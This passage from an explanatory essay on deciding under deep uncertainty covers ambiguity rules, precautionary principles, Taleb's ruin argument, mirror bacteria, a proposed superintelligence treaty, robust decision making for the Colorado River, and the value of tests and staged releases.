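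One reply is that Wald recommended the rule for people with no usable probabilities, and someone who can say "one in a billion" isn't in that position. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does use what people know, and it favours release whenever the top of the probability range is below 0.4%. But it depends only on the top of the range, in effect treating the ceiling on a risk as the best estimate. If nearly all the evidence pointed to 0.01% and one weak argument allowed 5%, the rule would still favour delay.

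Ellsberg thought that people who dislike ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, rather than expecting the worst. Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 0.1%, and someone takes a weighted average of the expected values at 0.1% and at 5%. They will choose delay once the 5% figure gets more than about 6% of the weight. Another remedy is to drop the probabilities judged least reliable before looking for the worst case. Either method reduces the influence of a weak argument, but someone has to choose the weight or the cut-off.

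### Regret and options nobody takes

Adding a third option can change how minimax regret ranks the first two, even if nobody chooses the third. Suppose the government could also release a much more powerful version, worth +10,000 if the technology is safe and −20,000 if it is harmful.

| Choice | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
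| Delay to study it | 9,940 | 0 | 9,940 |
| Release the powerful version | 0 | 19,900 | 19,900 |

Adding this option changes the result of the rule from delay to releasing the ordinary version, even though the payoffs of the original options haven't changed. A developer who wanted approval could therefore propose something extravagant to make the ordinary release look better.

The feeling of regret does depend on what people might have had, so a defender could say that a large missed opportunity should count. But that is a poor reason for a regulator to change a decision. The government could instead compare the options two at a time. In this example delay would beat both of the others, but with three or more possible states of the world, the comparisons can form a cycle in which each option loses to another.

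### When new information is unwelcome

Ranges can also give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of harm is exactly 0.3%. Release is then worth about 70 and delay about 60, so the government plans to release. First, a laboratory runs a test that is equally likely to give a high or a low reading. Nobody knows which reading indicates danger. Some committee members think harm is possible only if the reading is high, and others think it is possible only if the reading is low.

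After a high reading, a member who thinks it is the bad sign would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.6%, and a member who thinks the opposite would lower theirs to zero. A low reading would reverse their estimates. Either result widens the range from exactly 0.3% to between 0% and 0.6%. The worst expected value is then 39 for release and 59 for delay, so a government that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule will delay. If it foresees this, it should be willing to give up about 10 units to avoid seeing the result.

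Philosophers call this widening "dilation". Someone with a single probability has no reason to pay to avoid free information that serves only to help with a decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, no member of the committee has reasoned badly. Each has responded correctly to the result, but they disagree about what it means.

This reply explains why the range widens, but the disadvantage remains. The government would do better to commit in advance to releasing the technology whatever the test shows, or to find out first which reading is the bad sign. In practice, assessors can often avoid the problem by agreeing on how to interpret a test before anyone runs it.

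### Must rational belief be a single number?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person has a single probability, rather than a range, for every claim, however poor the evidence. He had to answer examples such as the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century, for which many philosophers think no precise figure could be justified.

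Elga imagined someone who cares only about money and knows she will be offered two bets on rain, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If she assigns rain a single probability, she will accept at least one bet, because A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%.

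Suppose instead that her range for rain is 10% to 80%. Some probabilities in the range favour each bet and others count against it, so many decision rules let her turn down A and then B. Elga considers it irrational to end up with nothing this way, since taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5.

Elga then looked for a rule that would stop her from rejecting both bets. Under one rule, rejecting A would narrow her probability range to 60–80%, so she would accept B. But then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather. She could also plan to accept B after rejecting A. Elga objected that the earlier offer doesn't change what B pays, so it shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money. He concluded that there was no acceptable rule.

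In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted that this rule escapes his criticism if the person looks ahead to her choice about B when deciding on A. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because adding it turns a worst expected value of −$5 into a certain gain of $5. If she rejects A, she will also reject B, whose worst expected value on its own is −$7.50, and end with nothing. She therefore accepts both. Elga also noted that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

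Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must make a series of choices. Even if he were right that ranges lead to bad sequences of choices, this would be a problem with the rules for choosing and wouldn't show that the evidence about rain or nuclear attack supports exactly one number. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, sides with Elga and uses his conclusion to dismiss the worry that altruists may have no reason to prefer any action over another.

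Elga's example is still a good warning for governments. An agency that judges each project separately by its worst case may reject two projects that would together guarantee a gain. This can happen when one project is beneficial only if a technology is safe and the other only if it is harmful. The agency can avoid this mistake by evaluating the projects together, whether or not its officials agree on the probability of harm.

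### Who chooses the range?

Anyone who uses a range doesn't have to defend a single figure, but still has to defend the ends of the range. The table shows how much the ends matter in the release-or-delay example. Hurwicz's rule favours release when the weight on the worst end is below the value in the last column.

| Range for the chance of harm | Worst expected value of release | Worst expected value of delay | Hurwicz weight must be below |
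|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.3% | 70 | 60 | Release at any weight |
| 0.01% to 1% | −1 | 58 | 40% |
| 0.01% to 5% | −405 | 52 | 8% |
| 0.01% to 20% | −1,920 | 28 | 2% |
| 1% to 5% | −405 | 52 | Delay at any weight |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, raising the top of the probability range from 0.3% to 1% changes the decision, and whoever chooses the experts can move the top. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, and including every answer would widen the range. Under a worst-case rule, adding one expert can change the decision if that expert gives a much higher probability than the others, but not if the expert gives a much lower one.

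Using the middle of the range as a compromise can favour either decision, depending on how the middle is calculated. Halfway between 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, which favours delay. Halfway in orders of magnitude is about 0.22%, which favours release. Elga objected to midpoint rules because, if the evidence can't justify a precise probability, it is odd to say that it justifies a precise price for every bet. Elga also noted that a range might need vague ends, because evidence too poor to support exactly 2% may not support a limit of exactly 5% either.

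A wide range of probabilities can result from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence. For example, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave a wider range than one witness would. People who treat the width as a measure of ignorance can therefore mistake a well-studied disagreement for a question nobody has examined.

The starting range also affects how much people can learn. Suppose the range is 0.01% to 5%, and a study produces a result ten times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is harmful. This lowers the top of the range to about 0.52%, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still favours delay. The result would have to be just over 13 times as likely for the rule to favour release. If the range starts at 0% to 100%, no such result can narrow it, because a committee member who is certain of harm stays certain. The rule then gives the same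 answer as maximin, however many reassuring studies come in. People who want to learn from studies have to exclude the extremes at the start, even if they have no evidence against them.

The payoffs need the same scrutiny as the probabilities. The example uses a range for the chance of harm but a single figure, −10,000, for its size. If the loss were 100,000, release would have the higher expected value only when the chance of harm was below about 0.04%. Two governments that agreed on a 0.1% chance of harm could therefore make opposite choices if one put the loss at 10,000 and the other at 100,000.

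## The precautionary principle and the risks of precaution

Governments often have to act before anyone can justify even a range of probabilities. For decades, regulators let people keep using asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was too late to prevent a great deal of illness. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. These rules differ so much that it can be reasonable to accept some and reject others.

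### Weak and strong versions

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments at a United Nations conference agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying affordable steps to protect the environment. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A government could accept it and still reject a measure as too expensive.

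A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to their statement, "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

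The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a general form that covers both versions. Under this form, people should respond to a threat with a remedy of at least a certain strength if the evidence for the threat and its seriousness each exceed some level. The table also includes the United Nations World Charter for Nature, which is stricter still.

| Version | Level of harm | Level of evidence | Response |
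|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, and make proponents prove safety |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects | Effects not fully understood | Don't proceed |

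None of the three versions sets a minimum level of evidence, which is the most important part when the catastrophe is untestable. We lack full certainty about any danger that someone makes up. The philosopher David Resnik proposed acting only on threats that are "plausible", meaning that they have scientific arguments behind them, such as a known mechanism or a close analogy. He added that a plausible threat can still be almost impossible. The ignition of the atmosphere was such a threat in 1942, when Teller could name the reaction but nobody had yet shown that it would die out.

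Some defenders of precaution would instead give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. Critics reply that this would distort what people believe about the world. It also confuses the estimate with the decision, since a regulator can think a chemical is probably safe and still restrict it. Toxicologists keep the two separate. They set a limit for people by taking a dose that animals tolerate and dividing it, usually by 100, without claiming that the chemical is 100 times as poisonous to humans. But this method needs an animal experiment, and there is no equivalent for a disaster that nobody can test on a small scale.

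### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked in 2006 when it makes sense to consider only the worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than a bullet. Sunstein points out that A might be better if the chance of getting the $100 were 99.99999%, but Gardiner's example assumes that nobody can assign such probabilities.

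Gardiner borrowed most of his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's work on justice. The first is that people don't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates. The range of 0.01% to 5% in the release-or-delay example is a borderline case. It is too wide to settle the decision, but using maximin would mean ignoring the information it does contain.

Gardiner also requires that people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Delaying the technology meant giving up 40 units if it was safe. People in a rich country might not mind that loss if it meant going without a slightly better television, but they would if it meant going without a cure for malaria.

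The rejected options must have possible outcomes that people can't accept, and the cautious option must have none. If delay could also end in a catastrophe, there is no safe minimum to fall back on. The threats must also be realistic, so that people don't base the decision on an invented danger. The Trinity test would have failed at least two of these conditions, because the physicists had calculations that strongly favoured one answer and the project's leaders cared a great deal about what they would lose by stopping.

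In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and is certain to prevent a possible loss of 10,000. Maximin and minimax regret recommend it, and so does expected value if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 10,000. If the precaution costs 1,000, the first two rules still recommend it, but expected value does so only if the chance of the loss is above 10%. Most arguments are about expensive precautions, and Gardiner's easy cases don't show which rule to follow there. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule captures what people think about the standard environmental cases.

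I would not call this a refutation.

A government can still use Gardiner's conditions to see what it has to show before it may ignore probabilities, and someone who wants to stop an experiment can check them one at a time.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, defends a stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies the rule only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. A gambler who loses half his money can still win it back, but if he loses everything, he can no longer bet. If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, the rule would forbid it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

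Part of Taleb and colleagues' argument is that small risks add up when they are repeated. If a society runs a 0.1% risk of ruin every year, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its chance of ruin is about 63%. Over 5,000 years, the chance of ruin is above 99%. Each year's risk looks reasonable on its own, and the reason for accepting it this year will apply again next year. They conclude that people should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

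That conclusion depends on people continuing to run the same level of risk. A society that runs a 0.1% risk once and then stops has a 0.1% chance of ruin. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and shrank by a hundredth of itself each year, the total chance of ruin over all future years would be less than 10%. The arithmetic is a good reason to limit the total risk and keep reducing it, but it doesn't show that every exposure is unacceptable.

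The other part of the argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This has the same drawback as Weitzman's infinite result. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and a 50% chance both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't show that the second is worse. It also gives no basis for choosing between an action and a ban if both carry some chance of ruin.

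Taleb and colleagues avoid forbidding everything by treating some risks as practically zero. Trillions of small variations have occurred in nature over three billion years without ending life, so we need not worry that an ordinary act such as scratching one's nose will end it. By the rule of three, three billion years without ruin imply that the yearly risk from such ordinary events is at most about one in a billion, though observation selection effects may weaken this evidence. The same reasoning can't be applied to a new technology, because it has no comparable record.

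Their rule therefore depends on separating local dangers from global ones. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate for small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident stays within a region. They apply the strict rule to genetically modified crops for two reasons. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody can then remove the genes from the wild population. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over enormous areas, so a hidden flaw could appear everywhere at once.

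But something can spread around the world without ruining it. A rule about ruin should cover genetically modified maize only if there is a credible account of how the maize could destroy the food supply or the biosphere beyond recovery. Taleb and colleagues mostly argue that nobody understands the risks well enough to exclude this, so they require very little evidence to apply the rule. Banning a modified crop can also do great harm. Golden rice, which is modified to supply a source of vitamin A, could help malnourished people. Taleb and colleagues answer that there are other ways to supply the vitamin. But if those ways failed, treating ruin as infinitely bad would mean that no number of deaths from malnutrition could justify planting the rice.

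They also argue that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. As with doubts about a safety argument, this holds only when the model gives disaster a low probability.

### Danger on both sides

Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. He takes this version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation can create such risks too, so the principle also forbids regulating.

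Precaution can cause harm by withholding benefits. A government that demands years of tests before approving a drug protects people from its side effects, but patients may die while they wait. Precaution can also push people towards a different danger. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

Regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein discusses an American proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might kill over 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, so spending $200 million a year would cause between four and about 29 deaths a year.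 A cautious person could therefore support the stricter limit by assuming the worst about arsenic, or oppose it by assuming the worst about the expense.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they tend to trust nature and distrust new technology.

Taleb and colleagues reply to a simpler form of this objection, that a cautious person could never cross the road. They argue that a pedestrian's death doesn't threaten the rest of humanity, so the rule about ruin doesn't apply. They also prefer precautions that remove something dangerous to those that add a new intervention, which may have unexpected effects. This answers the objection about the road, but not cases in which both options might lead to a global disaster. Removing something can also be dangerous, as when a country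 closes its nuclear reactors and has only coal to replace them.

Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he holds that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is. Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only much later. Some dangers are also uncertain in Knight's sense, meaning nobody can assign them probabilities. He treats irreversible harm separately in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

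In his 2024 paper, he limits the worst-case rule further. The rule has serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high costs or risks, destroy large benefits, or create new dangers of unknown probability. Before using the rule, a government can check whether it needs probabilities to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having anywhere in that range. The check doesn't settle the decision when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefits range from nothing to trillions of dollars.

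### Steel's reply

Steel describes the critics' case as a dilemma. The weak version of the principle is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version contradicts itself. A common reply is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. Steel thinks this isn't enough, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may meet the same minimum.

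Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have people first choose a safety target, then the lowest standard of evidence that gives a consistent result.

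Suppose the precautionary principle is used to avoid any energy policy that kills 100,000 people. If a possible mechanism for those deaths is enough evidence to reject a policy, the principle forbids nuclear power because of accidents, and also forbids banning it because coal would replace it. The contradiction disappears if the principle requires evidence that a hazard has already killed people on that scale. Air pollution from coal meets that standard and reactor accidents don't, so the principle rules out replacing reactors with coal but allows nuclear power.

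However, no untestable catastrophe could meet a standard of evidence that requires past deaths. A government that raised its standard that far to get a consistent answer about energy would have no protection against a new kind of disaster. And if the evidence for the danger is exactly as good as the evidence against the precaution, any standard will admit both or neither. Steel's method works best when one danger has clearly better support, and people still have to compare the evidence to find that out.

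### The proactionary principle and extreme benefits

Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone who wants to restrict this freedom should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities the restriction would destroy, and keep the restriction in proportion to the size and probability of the harm. More's supporters point out that few people understood the most useful inventions when they first appeared.

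More and Steel both ask for proportionality, so they disagree less about method than about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. More would let people proceed, which is a sensible default when they can learn about dangers early from experiments that do little harm, but not when the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself.

Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, makes the more modest complaint that policymakers study extreme losses with increasing care but neglect extreme gains. Rowell calls such gains "wonders" and gives curing cancer and wiping out mosquito-borne diseases as examples. Policy can make wonders more or less likely, just as it can with catastrophes. Rowell attributes the neglect partly to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

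Including an unlikely but enormous benefit can change a decision. In the release-or-delay example, release had the higher expected value only if the chance of harm was below about 0.4%. Suppose release also brings a 0.1% chance of a benefit worth 100,000 units, which adds 100 to its expected value. If delay would lose that chance for good, release is better whenever the chance of harm is below about 1.4%. If delay would preserve nine-tenths of the chance, the threshold rises only to about 0.5%. Extinction is permanent but a missed discovery can often be made later, so an optimist who cites a possible cure needs to show that caution would end the chance of finding it, or that many people would die waiting for it.

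### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, although chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some of them had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Immune systems recognise and break down bacteria with molecules that have to fit the shape of their targets, so the scientists' main worry was that mirror bacteria might escape much of this defence and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary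 bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to build mirror bacteria. They recommended against doing so unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but they supported continued work on mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Critics doubted that a mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory, where most of its food would have the wrong handedness and it would have to compete with microbes that have adapted over billions of years. The scientists had already argued that bacteria can grow on some nutrients that have no handedness. The argument about food concerns the probability of disaster, and researchers can safely test parts of it by growing ordinary bacteria on those nutrients. Critics also thought it too early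 to restrict something so remote, and feared that restrictions would spread to useful chemistry, which would be a harm caused by the precaution itself.

Mirror life comes close to meeting all of Gardiner's conditions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the possible harm is unacceptable, and the warning rests on a specific mechanism. People would also give up little by not creating mirror life, since chemists can make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Sunstein's objection has less force here than against a ban on nuclear power, because there is no obvious disaster that only a mirror bacterium could prevent.

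The decision is harder for the steps that come before a complete mirror organism. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Stopping before the ribosome would mean giving up that benefit, so a government could no longer claim that it had little to lose.

In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The committee's advice doesn't bind governments. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on global dangers and complained that the international community still had no plan for it.

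### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call for an international treaty that would stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Governments would monitor the advanced chips needed to train it and uphold the ban, by force if necessary. A public statement in October 2025 asked for a prohibition and, like the warning about mirror life, named conditions for lifting it: broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support.

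The two cases differ most in what people would give up. Many people expect advanced AI to bring the kind of wonders that Rowell describes, so Gardiner's condition about caring little for further gains doesn't hold for them. A treaty would also bring dangers, such as secret projects or a war over enforcement. Suppose it would halve the risk from AI but carry a 0.5% chance of an equally destructive war. Two people who agree on all this could still vote differently if they disagree about how large the risk from AI is. For someone who puts it at 20%, as the worried group in the 2023 forecasting project did, the treaty would lower the total risk to about 10.5%. For someone who agrees with the sceptics' 0.12%, it would raise the total to about 0.56%.

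Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, present a method for assessing whether decision-makers understand enough to make these decisions. The decision-maker has to understand the decision, how it is framed, the system and its surroundings, and the safety argument. The argument has to be logically consistent and based on evidence, its simplifications have to be accurate enough for the decision, and any disagreement with outside sources has to be explained. The decision-maker then has to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

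Barrett and colleagues found that the method could be applied both to a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI system to write code and to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Some of the evidence for the robot company could come from direct measurements. When uncertainty is extreme, however, the evidence may consist of theoretical arguments, which also need support. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet used their tests on real decision-makers, and applying the method to the book's argument doesn't show that the argument is right.

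The requirement to explain disagreement would be hard for both sides of the treaty debate to meet, and neither could do so by restating its own case. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why well-informed sceptics put the risk hundreds of times lower, and the sceptics would have to explain why many specialists put it so much higher.

Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can properly justify deploying an advanced AI system, or not deploying it, without enough understanding. Read strictly, this leads to the same paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle, because governments have to do one or the other even if they understand too little to justify either. But they also suggest that knowing we can't understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful. If a government could show why nobody can predict what a system would do, it would have a reason for caution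 that doesn't depend on choosing between 0.12% and 20%. It would still have to show that it understood the treaty's dangers better than those of the AI.

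## Acting in stages and keeping options open

A government that can't tell whether a risk is closer to 0.12% or 20% may not have to make up its mind immediately. It can take a reversible first step and decide in advance what new information would make it go further or turn back. How much this helps depends on whether any new information comes in time and whether everyone else waits too.

### Testing a policy against many futures

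An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials prepared for one, but not for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, so the preparations helped little against Covid-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and damage and prepare for the top ones. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, which excludes many of the catastrophes people argue about.

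In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed a method called robust decision making, which starts with the policies instead of a forecast. Analysts first list the policies under discussion, the uncertain factors that nobody controls, and the results people care about. They link these in a computer model and run each policy through hundreds to millions of possible futures, without having to say how likely each future is.

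The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. For example, a policy might fail mainly when growth is fast and clean technology improves slowly. They revise the policy to address that weakness, often by adding a rule for changing course, and use the computer to search for futures in which the new version fails. Finally, they show what each policy gains and gives up under different conditions, and leave the choice to the people responsible. A robust policy does reasonably well across a wide range of futures compared with the alternatives, even if it is the best policy in none of them. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which cuts emissions but eases off if the cuts become too expensive.

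### Planning for a shrinking river

One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010 demand was rising, and projections differed on how much water the river would carry later in the century. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river worked with RAND analysts to run the existing management rules through 23,508 futures, each with its own pattern of river flow and demand. The bureau already had a planning model, which simulated 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060.

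One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The existing rules tended to fail when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Similar conditions had occurred before, so people could take this weakness seriously without believing a climate forecast.

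The analysts then tested four lists of projects. Under each list, managers would start the next project only when reservoir levels and recent flows fell below set values, so they would build less in a wet future than in a dry one. In futures with declining flow, the two lists that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A list with more environmentally focused projects cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. Saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012, *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*), so people who disagreed about the climate could agree to start with those projects.

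In later work, Bloom found that if the chance of the most severe decline reached about 30%, the projects in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would then need bigger changes, such as water markets or new technology. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes an unexpectedly severe and long drought in the basin. The analysts had identified long droughts as a danger without having to predict this one. It is harder to tell whether the study improved the states' decisions, because nobody knows what they would have done without it.

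### When there is no model to run

Engineers have a good model of a reservoir, in which water that flows in either stays, flows out, evaporates or seeps away. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of an AI system, or of how mirror bacteria would spread through soil. A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, recommends using the same kind of software to generate thousands of AI scenarios and look for policies that do well in almost all of them. This can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but if the model leaves out the mechanism that matters, no run will include it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have kept varying the numbers in their energy budget without finding the more complicated kind of burning they were worried about.

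Choosing which futures to test can also bring in assumptions about probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust policies seem attractive only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. In the release-or-delay example, release was the better choice when the chance of harm was below about 0.4%. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 values between 0.01% and 5%. If she spaces them evenly, release is better for about 80 of them, but if she spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, it is better for nearly 600. Anyone who recommends the option that does better in most of the tested futures has in effect treated them all as equally likely.

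Mogensen and Thorstad also question why people should settle for a policy that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This is a serious problem for anyone who regards robust decision making as a theory of what makes a decision right. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), considers this interpretation among others. The objection matters less if the method is a way of searching for policies. The essay describes how analysts can use a first round of results to find policies they hadn't considered, which is useful whichever rule they use to make the final choice.

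### What a test is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains the value of keeping an option open. Suppose a government can preserve a forest or let a company clear it, and will later know more about what the forest is worth. If it preserves the forest now, it can still have it cleared later, but it can't bring back a forest that is gone. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives waiting an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. But the government gains nothing from keeping the choice open if it will know no more in ten years than it does today. Arrow and Fisher also accepted that, although irreversibility lowers the net benefit of clearing the forest, the benefit may still be large enough to justify it.

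We can put a number on this using the release-or-delay payoffs. If the chance of harm is 1%, the average payoff is −1 for release and 58.4 for delay, so the government should delay. Suppose it can first run a quick, free test that is never wrong. There is a 99% chance that the technology passes, in which case the government releases it and gets 100. Otherwise it delays and gets −100. The average payoff is then 98, so the test adds 39.6 units. The government should run an equally accurate test that is slower or more expensive only if the expense and the losses from waiting total no more than 39.6 units.

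A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of harmful technologies. The value falls from 98 to 78.2, because there is now a 0.2% chance of releasing something harmful. If the test misses 40%, the value is 58.4, the same as delaying without a test. A pass would then lower the chance of harm only from 1% to about 0.4%, where release and delay are equally good. If the test misses more than 40%, the government should delay even after a pass, so it gains nothing by running the test.

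People who are more worried to begin with need a better test.

| Chance of harm beforehand | Best choice without a test | Value with a perfect test | Test adds value if it misses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release (89.9) | 99.8 | 100% |
| 1% | Delay (58.4) | 98 | 40% |
| 5% | Delay (52) | 90 | 8% |
| 20% | Delay (28) | 60 | 1.6% |

Everyone in the table gains from a good enough test. The optimist in the first row gains because it might catch a danger, and the others gain because it might let them go ahead. They can agree to pay for the test without agreeing on the risk, but they may still disagree about what to do after seeing the result. If the technology passes a test that misses a real danger 20% of the time, someone who initially put the risk at 1% should be willing to release the technology, but someone who started at 5% should not.

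False alarms do less damage in this example. Suppose the test catches every harmful technology but also flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, it would flag 10 harmful ones and 99 safe ones. About nine in ten alarms would be false, but the test would still raise the value from 58.4 to 94. However, people may lose patience with a test that is so often wrong. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

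### Releasing a little at a time

A developer can also test a technology by releasing it on a small scale first. Suppose a pilot project would reveal any danger, but would do 100 units of damage if the technology is harmful. With a 1% chance of harm, this plan is worth 97, almost as much as a perfect test in advance. But if the danger is an organism that could spread around the world after a single escape, the pilot could do the full 10,000 units of damage. The plan would then be worth −1, the same as an ordinary release.

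The pilot also has to be large enough to reveal the danger. Alexander's patient survived three doses of a drug and died of the fourth. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published the full version after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release was a reasonable way to learn about GPT-2, but it couldn't show what people would do with much more capable models.

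A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it after release, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) can't recall the copies.

### Tripwires and the evidence dilemma

In the International AI Safety Report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early signs of danger, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to act.

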